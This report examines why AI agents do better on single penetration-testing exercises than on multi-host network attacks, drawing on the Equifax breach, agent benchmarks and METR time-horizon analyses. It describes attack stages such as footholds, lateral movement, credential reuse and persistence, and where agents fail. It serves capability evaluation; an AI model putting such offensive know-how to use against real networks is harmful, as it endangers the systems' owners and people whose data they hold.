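# Why AI agents do better at single penetration-testing tasks than at attacks across a network

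## What attacking a network adds to attacking one machine

A penetration test is a simulated attack that an organisation commissions on its own computer systems to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Human specialists have long done this work, but researchers have more recently tried to automate it with AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses what to do next. In 2025, such agents solved many small, self-contained hacking exercises but mostly failed at attacks that had to pass through many connected machines. The gap narrowed in 2026, when some models completed whole simulated network attacks. Explaining the gap, or why it narrowed, requires knowing what an attacker must do on a network beyond what a single machine requires.

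### The stages of a penetration test

Penetration testers may receive the source code and a plan of the system (white-box testing), or they may start with no inside knowledge and learn about the target only by interacting with it from outside (black-box testing). *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of automated penetration testing, covers only black-box testing. Security professionals have several standard schemes for dividing such an attack into stages. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages, and a framework called MITRE ATT&CK breaks them down further into tactics, techniques and procedures. This report uses a simpler division into five stages.

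The tester starts with reconnaissance, finding out which hosts (machines on the network, such as web servers, workstations or database servers) exist and what software they run. The tester then gains first access by exploiting a weakness in one host, which provides a foothold inside the network. A foothold often carries only the limited rights of an ordinary account, so the tester next looks for higher privileges, ideally those of an administrator. In lateral movement, the tester goes from the compromised host to another host on the same network. The attack ends when the tester reaches the goal, such as obtaining a copy of a customer database.

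In practice the stages repeat. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI agents on simulated networks, describes expert testers as working in a loop. They choose a task, carry it out, update their record of what they know and control, and choose again. A successful task yields either new knowledge, such as the location of a sensitive file, or a new asset, such as access to another host. After gaining access to a new host, testers return to reconnaissance because they may now be able to reach machines they couldn't reach before.

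### How an agent works

An agent runs a similar loop. The model reads its instructions and writes a command. A separate program runs the command on a computer with access to the target and adds the output to the text the model reads before writing the next command. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs its actions. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a model and modules for perception, memory, planning and action. The scaffold supplies most of the modules. The model by itself retains nothing of the attack between turns, so it can use what it found ten commands ago only if the scaffold has kept that information in the text or can retrieve it.

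A model can take only a limited amount of that text into account at once. This limit, the context window, is measured in tokens, each roughly a short word. In May 2025 Xu and colleagues listed a window of 200,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a million for several rivals. If each command and its output add 2,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window is full after a hundred commands, and the scaffold has to start deleting or summarising older material. If the summary omits a password from an early command, the agent cannot use it later.

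A token budget is a separate limit on all the text that the model may read and write in one attempt. Because the model rereads the accumulated text on every turn, token use grows faster than the number of commands. In the example above, the model reads about 10 million tokens over a hundred turns. That order of magnitude is realistic, since Peng and colleagues used over 10 billion tokens for a little more than 1,500 logged runs when they compared 15 systems on self-contained exercises, or about 7 million a run. A budget that is ample for one web application may run out before the agent has finished mapping a network.

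### The Equifax breach, stage by stage

In 2017 attackers stole the personal data of more than 145 million people from Equifax, a US credit-reporting company. The breach is a useful example because several public bodies reconstructed it and researchers have since built test networks modelled on it. According to Singer and colleagues, the attackers exploited a known flaw in two public web servers, found credentials (usernames and passwords) in plain text on one of them, used these to get into database servers, and took data from 48 databases.

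The official accounts complicate this outline slightly. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes attackers who started on a single server, which hosted a portal where consumers disputed errors in their credit reports. From there they searched other databases and found a repository containing personal data and unencrypted credentials. They used those credentials to get from the portal's three databases to 48 unrelated ones. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, also says the credentials were in storage connected to the portal's databases. In this version, the credentials were one hop further into the network than the outline suggests, so an attacker who searched only the web server would have missed them. The stages also overlap, because the credentials gave the attackers wider rights and access to other systems at once.

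In March 2017, two months before the theft began, unidentified individuals used the same flaw to enter the same Equifax portal. According to GAO, they confirmed that they could run commands but took no data. Running commands would have been a full solution to an exercise with one target, but at Equifax it was only the first stage of an attack, and the stages that affected customers came later.

Attacking a network can add a delay between finding a piece of information and using it. In the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wu Zhiyong* (2020), an indictment of four members of China's armed forces, prosecutors allege that the intruders obtained credentials through the access they gained on about 13 May. The earliest dated use of those credentials in the indictment is 5 July, more than seven weeks later, and on 6 and 7 July the intruders allegedly used other accounts on two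 further databases. In a simulated attack the delay is more likely to be hours, but the attacker still has to notice that a string of characters on one host will matter on another, record it, and have it available when it is needed. For an agent, that depends on what remains in its context window.

An attacker also cannot see the whole target from any one place. Equifax's databases sat on nonpublic servers, so an outsider who scanned the company's public addresses would have learned little about them. The internet-facing portal server could reach the databases, so the attackers could see more of the network once they controlled it. How much an attacker can see from each new machine depends on how the owner has divided the network. Equifax officials told GAO that the databases were not isolated from one another, which is why one set of stolen credentials gave the attackers such wide access.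 On a better divided network, an attacker would have to assemble a map from many partial views and remember which host each view came from.

Much of the effort in a network attack leads nowhere, even when individual steps succeed. In the Equifax breach, the attackers sent about 9,000 queries to the databases and found unencrypted personal data 265 times, or about once in every 34 queries (House Oversight Committee, 2018). A query can run correctly and return a table of no interest, and an attacker can break into a host that holds nothing useful and connects to no other machines. On a single target almost any success is progress, but on a network the attacker has to decide after each one whether to dig further there or try elsewhere.

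Finally, an attacker must keep the access they already have while working on something else. The Equifax attack lasted 76 days. The Department of Justice alleges that the intruders installed new means of remote access on about 16 June and again on 10 July, which preserved their access but gave them no new data. They were also lucky that Equifax's device for inspecting network traffic had been unable to inspect encrypted traffic for about ten months, because a digital certificate had expired. On 29 July staff renewed the certificate, and an administrator recognised signs of the intrusion. The next day the company took the portal offline. An active defender, meaning a person or system that watches for an attack and responds while it is under way, can therefore undo weeks of work by cutting off one host on which the rest of the attack depends.

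### Many steps and many hosts

A multi-host attack chain is a sequence of dependent steps in which the attacker uses access gained on one host to reach the next. A long attack on a single machine does not qualify. An agent may need a dozen steps to go from a web server's login page to administrator rights on that server, but it connects to only one machine, every output describes that machine, and any clue it finds concerns the host where it will use it. An attack across many machines may need only a few kinds of step. At Equifax, the attackers used stolen credentials to open one database after another.

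According to Singer and colleagues, some earlier studies used tasks that take one action on one host, others used tasks with a series of stages on one host, and very few tested language-model agents on networks of several hosts and subnetworks.

Long attacks are difficult for agents even without a network. Peng and colleagues included an exercise in which an agent had to combine several vulnerabilities. In 83.3 percent of the runs, the agent either failed to find all the vulnerabilities or failed to combine them. When an agent fails on a network, it is therefore unclear from the failure alone whether the cause was the number of steps or the spread across hosts. Researchers who have tried to explain the gap disagree on this point. If the cause is small errors multiplying, a long attack on one machine should be about as hard as an equally long attack across ten.

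### Three kinds of test

The smallest kind of test is the isolated task, with one target and one goal. Most come from capture the flag (CTF) competitions, security exercises in which solving a planted problem reveals a secret string, the "flag". In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) tests models, Ghanem (2025) explained that these tasks are appealing because a program can grade them by checking the agent's string, and because results from human players are available for comparison. But players publish their solutions online, so a model may have seen them in training. Even a CTF exercise with several machines tends to be a handful of small Linux systems that can all reach one another, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout, and real red herrings are rare.

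Attacking a single, deliberately insecure machine is a longer test. The agent starts outside the machine and has to do reconnaissance, gain access and raise its privileges, in that order. This covers most stages of a penetration test, but not lateral movement.

A cyber range is a simulated network of several hosts, built to practise or measure whole attacks. Ghanem described ranges with firewalls between hosts, more than one operating system, and monitoring tools that show whether the agent would have set off an alarm. Designers can also spread clues across the network, so that a document on one part might reveal the architecture of another. He thought it was hard to create such coherent trails with software that assembles ranges automatically from a stock of weaknesses, so realistic ranges take a lot of skilled labour. AISI's ranges at that time started with the attacker already having initial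 access, so an agent's results on them measure what it can do after the stage at which many isolated tasks end.

### Why the choice of score matters

The simplest measure is whether the agent reached the goal. On a network with several valuable assets, Singer and colleagues count an attack as a success if the agent obtains at least one of them. They also measure the share of assets captured. An agent that copies one database on a network with 48 succeeds by the first measure but scores about 2 percent by the second. A separate measure, reliability, is the likelihood that any given run succeeds. It is useful because repeated runs can make an agent look more reliable than it is. An agent with a one-in-five chance per run has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in five runs.

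Evaluators can instead count the steps an agent completes. Ghanem said his team split tasks into predetermined checkpoints because a pass-or-fail result showed little about how far an agent had got.

On a chain of dependent steps a goal-reached score can never exceed the average share of steps completed. To reach the goal a run must complete all the steps, while a run that stops early still earns credit for the steps behind it. The two scores also drift apart as the chain lengthens. Take an invented agent that completes each step with a probability of 90 percent, whatever happened before, and stops at its first failure:

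| Steps in the chain | Runs that reach the goal | Average number of steps completed | Average share of steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 3.7 | 74% |
| 10 | 35% | 5.9 | 59% |
| 30 | 4% | 8.6 | 29% |

When an attack grows from ten steps to thirty, the goal-reached score drops to about an eighth of its value. The share of steps completed only halves, and the number completed rises. These figures assume that agents fail at a constant rate and that all steps are equally hard. Neither is true in practice, but the direction of the effect does not depend on those assumptions.

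The same arithmetic affects how progress looks over time. If one model always stops after the sixth of ten steps and its successor after the ninth, both have a goal-reached score of zero, and a third model that completes one more step scores 100 percent. A step count would show the improvement from each model to the next. But step counts can mislead too, because the early steps of an attack may be easy, and an attacker who completes nine of ten steps may still get nothing of value. Results on isolated tasks are mostly reported as goal-reached scores and results on cyber ranges often as step counts, so comparing the published figures tends to make the gap between single targets and networks look smaller than it is.

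## How the same agents score on single targets and on networks

Measuring the gap requires giving the same agents both kinds of task, since a difference between two separate studies may only reflect different models or scaffolds. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, running five published agent systems with four models each: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

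The tests used three sets of targets. The first, XBOW, consists of 104 web exercises in the style of capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, which typically take one to three steps. The second had 13 deliberately vulnerable single machines from the training sites Hack The Box and VulnHub, and an agent had to take over each machine completely. The third was GOAD (Game of Active Directory), a practice network of five Windows hosts, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps over several hosts. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across an organisation. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five systems, taking the best of three attempts.

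| Model | Web tasks solved (of 104) | Single machines taken over (of 13) | Network hosts taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27–39% | 4–6 | 0–1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35–44% | 4–6 | 0–2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37–46% | 4–7 | 0–2 |
| GPT-5 | 40–49% | 4–8 | 1–2 |

Averaged over all twenty pairings of system and model, the agents succeeded on 39 percent of the web tasks, 44 percent of the single machines and 15 percent of the network's hosts. Scores drop on the network but not on the single machines, even though each machine involves 9 to 22 subtasks and the web tasks are short. No pairing took more than two of the five hosts, so every pairing would get zero if scored only on whether it reached the goal for the whole network.

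Better models did little to help the agents attack across a network. Deng and colleagues repeated the test on four of the systems with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Web scores rose to between 38 and 61 percent, but the systems still took at most two hosts. The paper describes these later figures as averages in one place and as best-of-three results in another, but the maximum of two hosts holds either way. Only Deng and colleagues' own new system did better, taking four hosts.

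One of the five original systems, Cochise, complicates the comparison because its designers built it for attacks on Active Directory. It had the best result on GOAD with every model, where its specialised knowledge evidently gained it about one extra host, but it never scored above 4 of 13 on the single machines. XBOW tests knowledge of web flaws and GOAD of Windows networks, so an agent that knew little about Windows would show some of the same drop even if GOAD were a single machine.

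### Real web applications and larger networks

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) tested six newer models on both kinds of task. Each model ran inside a general-purpose coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. The web track has 15 real applications with 110 vulnerabilities. Of these, 56 were already public, 18 were unknown until the researchers reported them to the developers, and the researchers planted the other 36. The network track has eight cyber ranges with 156 internal hosts, of which 43 lie on an attack path and the rest are decoys or supporting services. Agents had 150 steps for a web task and 500 for a range.

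Liu and colleagues ran every test with and without hints. Full hints on the web track gave the location and type of each vulnerability. On the ranges they gave the network's layout and the specific weaknesses in it. These are average success rates over three runs:

| Model | Web, no hints | Ranges, no hints | Web, full hints | Ranges, full hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% | 33.0% | 46.3% |
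| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 15.0% | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 13.0% | 20.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% | 10.0% | 13.0% |

Taken at face value, these figures show no gap at all. Without hints every model scored higher on the ranges than on the web applications, and with full hints the six models split evenly. (The range figures for Claude Opus 4.7 leave out 12 runs in which the model refused to attack.)

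The reason is mostly how each track is scored. On the web track, an agent starts with only an address and gets full marks only if it finds every vulnerability, about seven per application, whereas a real intruder needs just one. On the ranges, an agent scores for each host it takes over, including the entry host, and one working vulnerability is enough to take over a host. The web track is therefore much harder than an isolated task like XBOW's, and the range score includes credit for work that an isolated task would also cover.

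When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 which pages of a web application were vulnerable, its score rose from 16.1 to 32.1 percent. Naming the type of vulnerability added almost nothing, so the agent's main difficulty was finding the right page. On the ranges, a map of the network raised the score only from 31.7 to 32.5 percent. The score rose substantially only when the agent was also told the network's weaknesses.

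Distance also mattered within a single application. GPT-5.5 found 35 percent of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11 percent of those six interactions away. Agents' difficulty with networks may partly be a difficulty with anything that takes a long search to reach.

The best agents took nearly every host in some ranges and got no further than the entry point in others. In one range, GPT-5.5 worked through three segments of the network, using administrator credentials from the first host to get into the second, but never found the credentials for its last target. In another range, which no agent solved, agents needed to find credentials for a source code repository in a company wiki. They broke into the wiki's server but failed to search the wiki properly. The Equifax attackers also had to search for credentials.

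### Models that pass the parts and fail the whole

Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities, distinguishes three levels of test in *CyScenarioBench*, its set of simulated operations. A task covers one skill, a path is a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack, and a campaign is a full attack with several possible routes, some of which lead nowhere. Irregular reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put those tasks in order, follow a branching plan or recover from their own mistakes.

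This is an evaluator's general observation, given without success rates, so it doesn't show how large the gap is. It is still useful because models can't have read the solutions, which they could have done for most of the tests above. Irregular builds its scenarios from scratch, based on real incidents, and keeps them private.

### Do published solutions explain the gap?

If models have seen the solutions to single-target exercises but not to network attacks, their single-target scores will be too high and the gap will look too wide. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their 13 machines, which all have public walkthroughs. The risk is probably smaller for XBOW, which Peng and colleagues drew their exercises from to limit contamination. But its tasks are openly available, so newer models could have been trained on them.

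In Deng and colleagues' test, the average web score was 39 percent and the network score was 15 percent. For memorised solutions to explain the whole difference, the model would have to have solved about three in five of its successful web tasks only because it had seen the answer.

Between May and August 2025, Deng and colleagues entered their own system in a live Hack The Box season with 13 newly released machines, whose solutions stayed secret until the season ended. It completed 10 of them, including all eight rated easy or medium. That system is stronger than the five in the baseline test, so the result doesn't rule out that contamination raised their scores. But an agent could evidently take over whole machines in 2025 without a published solution, which makes it unlikely that contamination explains most of the single-machine successes.

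### Are the two scores comparable?

Deng and colleagues count solved tasks on XBOW but captured hosts on GOAD, where an agent gets partial credit, so in this respect their table understates the gap. But the table doesn't show whether GOAD is harder because its steps form a chain or because each step is harder.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out one way to separate the two. The evaluator divides an operation into steps and scores each from 0 to 10 by how hard it would be for a human. Up to 3.9 means that a newcomer to security research could do it, and 4.0 to 6.9 requires an experienced researcher. The score for the whole operation is

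P/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n steps and P is a separate score, also out of 10, for the planning that holds them together. Because of the exponentials, the hardest steps dominate and easy ones add little. Subtracting n − 1 means that steps with a score of zero add nothing.

Irregular applied this to a ten-step operation modelled on APT29, a Russian espionage group. The hardest step, lateral movement, scored 3.4, so a newcomer could manage any single step. The whole operation scored 5.4, in the range of an experienced researcher. Planning accounts for 0.84 of the two-point difference, and the accumulation of steps for the rest. These weights are Irregular's best estimates of difficulty for people, and different things may be hard for models. Still, the example shows how an operation can be a level harder than any of its steps. Deng and colleagues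 have no comparable scores for XBOW and GOAD, so we can't tell from their table how much of the drop comes from chaining.

Reporting the best of three runs raises both scores, but probably raises the network score more. On XBOW, the best baseline system in the later test scored 61 percent in its best run and 59 percent on average, so the choice of run hardly mattered. It can matter much more on a five-host network. An agent that captures one host in 20 percent of its runs and none in the rest averages 0.2 hosts, but its best of three runs will include a captured host about half the time. If Deng and colleagues had reported averages for GOAD, the gap would probably be wider. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, counting a target as solved if any of three attempts succeeded added about 12 points to GPT-5.5's score on both tracks.

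GOAD's small size is a more serious objection. An agent with an independent 40 percent chance of compromising each of five hosts would compromise one or none about a third of the time, so a single score of one out of five is very weak evidence of its ability. Twenty low scores are harder to explain by luck, but they all come from the same network, and one unusually difficult step in GOAD would lower all of them. Although the baseline comparison is good evidence that agents did badly on this network, it is weak evidence of how much worse they do on networks in general.

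### Comparisons from August and September 2026

The most recent comparison, *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, September 2026), tested one stage of an attack, in which an agent that already has a foothold tries to set up access that survives restarts and the loss of its original credentials. Five models used the same scaffold to attempt 203 tasks on one host and 65 on several hosts. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

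| Model | One host | Several hosts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.4% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.4% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.9% | 16.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.5% | 27.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27.6% | 10.8% |

Every model did worse with several hosts, but the drop ranged from 4 points for GLM-5.2 to 22 for Claude Sonnet 5. A general difficulty with networks would not obviously explain such a wide range. Some decline is expected because the single-host and multi-host sets contain different tasks, and an agent has to secure every target host to pass a multi-host task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro acted on at least one target host in 67.7 percent of the multi-host tasks, but on all of them in only 23.1 percent.

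A month earlier, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *RangeFactory*. They generated 1,148 small networks, each with three vulnerable hosts in successive layers, and recorded how far an agent got in each run. The single-host and network scores therefore come from the same run and use the same scale and entry host. The agents knew which public vulnerability affected each target and had any credentials they needed. This may have let them draw on their training data, but it applied to all three hosts. Each agent had 300 turns and one hour.

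| Model | Took the first host | Took all three | Share of footholds that led to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

The gap remains without the scoring problems. Between a quarter and a half of the runs that gained a foothold failed to complete the attack. This gap is much smaller than the one between XBOW and GOAD, where agents that solved at least 40 percent of XBOW's web tasks compromised at most two of GOAD's five hosts, and some compromised none.

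The drop is also smaller than three attacks in a row would suggest. If Kimi-K3 had a 73.8 percent chance at each host, independently of the others, it would complete 40 percent of the networks, but it completed 56 percent. The other three models also beat the same kind of estimate. This may be partly because runs that get past the first host tend to be on easier networks. But these results give no sign that a host is harder to attack merely because it comes second or third, at least when the agent knows the host's vulnerability.

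Jiang and colleagues also ran the agents without full information, giving them only an entry address and an objective. In its logged runs, Kimi-K3 still compromised the first host 46 percent of the time, but it compromised all three only 15 percent of the time. About a third of its footholds therefore led to a complete attack, compared with about three quarters when it had full information. Most real attackers, like the agents on GOAD, start without a list of what is vulnerable, so their rate is probably closer to a third.

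Adding irrelevant machines had a smaller effect. Jiang and colleagues placed the same attack paths in networks of about 7 visible machines and of about 50, again with full information. Each model's success rate was about 10 percentage points lower in the larger networks. The agents also used 51 to 74 percent more tool calls there, which leaves less of a fixed budget for the attack itself.

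## The view that small errors multiply over a long chain

The simplest explanation of the gap is that an attack across many hosts has more steps than an isolated task. Each step can go wrong, and one failure may end the attack. This explanation does not require networks to pose any special difficulty. If each of n dependent steps succeeds with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. The table applies this to 32 steps, the length of a simulated corporate attack that the AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test models. The last column gives the length of chain that the agent would finish half the time.

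| Success per step | Success over 32 steps | Steps in a chain it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 7 |
| 95% | 19% | 14 |
| 98% | 52% | 34 |
| 99% | 72% | 69 |
| 99.7% | 91% | 231 |

To complete 90 percent of its 32-step attacks, an agent needs a success rate of about 99.7 percent per step. Short exercises barely distinguish such an agent from one with a rate of 95 percent per step. On a two-step task, the two agents succeed 99 and 90 percent of the time, but over 32 steps their success rates are 91 and 19 percent.

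The formula roughly matches one result from Deng and colleagues but greatly underestimates another. Their baseline agents solved 39 percent of web tasks. If we assume two steps per task, the agents succeeded at 62 percent of steps. At that rate, they should complete a five-step attack about 10 percent of the time, which is close to the 15 percent of hosts they took over on the Windows network. The single machines involved 9 to 22 subtasks each. At 62 percent per subtask, the agents should have taken over fewer than 2 percent of those machines, but they took over 44 percent.

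One problem with this view is that the success rate per step depends on what researchers choose to count as a step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps of AISI's attack into nine milestones. A 30 percent chance of finishing that attack works out to a success rate of 96.3 percent per step or 87.5 percent per milestone.

### A failure rate per minute of human work

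Measuring a task's length by the time a human would need avoids having to count steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on long tasks, does this for software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by timing people, and fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate at different task lengths. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and its 80 percent horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons are measured in human working time, not in how long the agent runs.

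Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, measured by the time a human would need. In this model, each minute of the task carries the same chance of failure, however much the agent has already completed. If h is the 50 percent horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, then it completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h), so doubling the length squares the probability. An hour-long task has the same chance of success whether we count it as one 60-minute step or six 10-minute steps.

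On this view, an agent's half-life alone can produce a large gap between its success on single tasks and on network attacks. AISI estimates that its 32-step attack would take a human 20 hours. An agent with a half-life of five hours would complete a one-hour exercise 87 percent of the time but a 20-hour attack only 6 percent. These figures are only an illustration, since a half-life measured mostly on software tasks may not apply to hacking. In *Time horizon limitations* (2026), METR warns that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude.

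Ord took the good fit of a constant failure rate to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that an agent must complete all of them, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. Human success fell more slowly as tasks got longer. People completed about half of the 90-minute tasks and more than 20 percent of the 12-hour tasks, compared with the 6 percent or so that a constant failure rate would predict for the 12-hour tasks. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier errors, though he noted that pooling people of different ability could produce the same curve.

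### Errors when the plan is already known

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) examined why capable models fail at easy steps, using a task that required neither planning nor outside knowledge. Each model was given a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that share would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

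Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduced it. It fell further as they added more errors. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue an error-filled text with more errors. Length alone barely affected models with more than 200 billion parameters, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy. For an agent that self-conditions, pⁿ overestimates the chance of completing the chain, because one mistake makes the next more likely.

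The effect disappeared in models that reason before answering. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate on turn 100 with an entirely wrong record as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues also tested how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 2,176, which implies about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5. But in the tests by Deng and colleagues, GPT-5 took at most two of five hosts on a network where a full attack takes five to ten steps. Slips in carrying out a known plan can't explain that result. An attacking agent also has to find its steps among a very large number of possible actions. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

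The simple formula does fairly well when the steps of a task resemble one another. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 runs on generated tasks of varying length, compared three shapes of decline. A geometric decline, in which every added step multiplies the success rate by the same factor, fitted best in 28 of 36 pairings of model and task. In the other eight, the success rate dropped at a threshold length, and strong models stayed nearly perfect until they reached it. The type of task affected the speed of decline almost as much as the choice of model.

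### Trying a failed step again

An attacker can often retry a failed step, unlike in a long sum, where one wrong addition makes the total wrong. An agent that succeeds at 80 percent of steps and never retries would finish a 32-step chain less than once in a thousand runs. With up to three independent tries per step, it would succeed at 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2 percent of steps and finish 77 percent of chains, while needing only 1.24 tries per step on average.

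This assumes that the agent notices every failure. If it overlooks one failure in ten and carries on, its success rate per step is 97 percent and it finishes only 38 percent of the chains. If it overlooks half of its failures, it finishes 2 percent.

An agent gets an error message when a password is rejected, but not when it searches a server and misses the credentials there. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original study of time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read records of failed runs. They found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action, but still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out relevant information. Telling a model to check its own work may not be enough, since this didn't fully remove self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' experiments.

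The tries must also be independent, but a model that lacks the knowledge for a step will probably fail at it again. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a single run succeeds about half the time overall. Three tries would raise that rate to 88 percent if they were independent on every task. With METR's pattern, they would raise it to only about 62 percent, because retrying helps with about a third of the tasks.

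The same pattern appears across METR's data. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which all of a model's runs on a task had the same result 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. Each of these runs started the task from the beginning. But within an attack, an agent that has seen one method fail can try another, so retrying a step may work better than these figures suggest.

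### The 50 and 80 percent horizons

If the failure rate is constant, a model's 80 percent horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times its 50 percent horizon, or about 3.1 times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes, about four times shorter than its 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80 percent horizons were generally four to six times shorter.

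The mismatch was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025. On METR's older task suite, its 50 percent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes, according to the METR announcement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A constant error rate would put the 80 percent horizon at 93 minutes (289 × 0.322), so the model failed at short tasks more often than its 50 percent horizon implied.

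Measurement error probably doesn't account for all of this. METR's 95 percent interval for the 50 percent horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and even the lower end implies an 80 percent horizon of 35 minutes. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that METR later corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. After a 20 percent cut, the predicted 80 percent horizon would still be 74 minutes.

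The 27-minute figure is uncertain too. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80 percent horizons are off by an order of magnitude. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the older suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The time a task takes a human is also an unreliable guide to how hard it is for a model. Commenters on LessWrong noted that Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks, most of which were in cybersecurity, but about half of the four-to-16-hour tasks.

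In February 2026 Ord abandoned the constant failure rate because of an analysis by Hamilton (2026), as he explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^k), in which λ sets the timescale and k determines how the failure rate changes over a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for humans. At k = 0.6 the 80 percent horizon would be 15 percent of the 50 percent horizon, which is closer to the 9 percent observed for Opus 4.5. However, Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted no better overall than METR's own.

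The curve can fall even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its failure rate never changes within a task, yet across all tasks its 50 percent horizon is about three hours and its 80 percent horizon about 40 minutes. This happens because the hard tasks lower the overall success rate at short lengths, while the easy tasks raise it at long ones. The ratio between the two horizons is 4.5, which is within the range that Kwa and colleagues found. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

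Zhao proves that a curve of this kind can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. He then uses repeated runs to separate changes in the rate within a task from differences in difficulty between tasks. If a model's runs on the same task nearly always have the same result, the tasks must differ widely in difficulty, and those differences can account for the apparent fall in the failure rate. After allowing for them, Zhao finds no evidence that the rate falls, and for five leading models in METR's older data it appears to rise. Errors that make later errors more likely could explain the rise, but so could tasks whose difficulty grows faster than the time humans need. The result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data and, for METR's newer suite, on how METR obtained the human times.

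### Where a long attack fails

Testing an agent on a single attack with a fixed list of steps avoids the problem of mixing tasks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps. If every step is equally hard, a 30 percent completion rate implies that the chance of completing each step is p = 0.963. An agent that stops at its first failure would then complete p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p) steps on average, or about 18. The reported average is higher because the seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18 steps, rather than the 12 the formula predicts for them.

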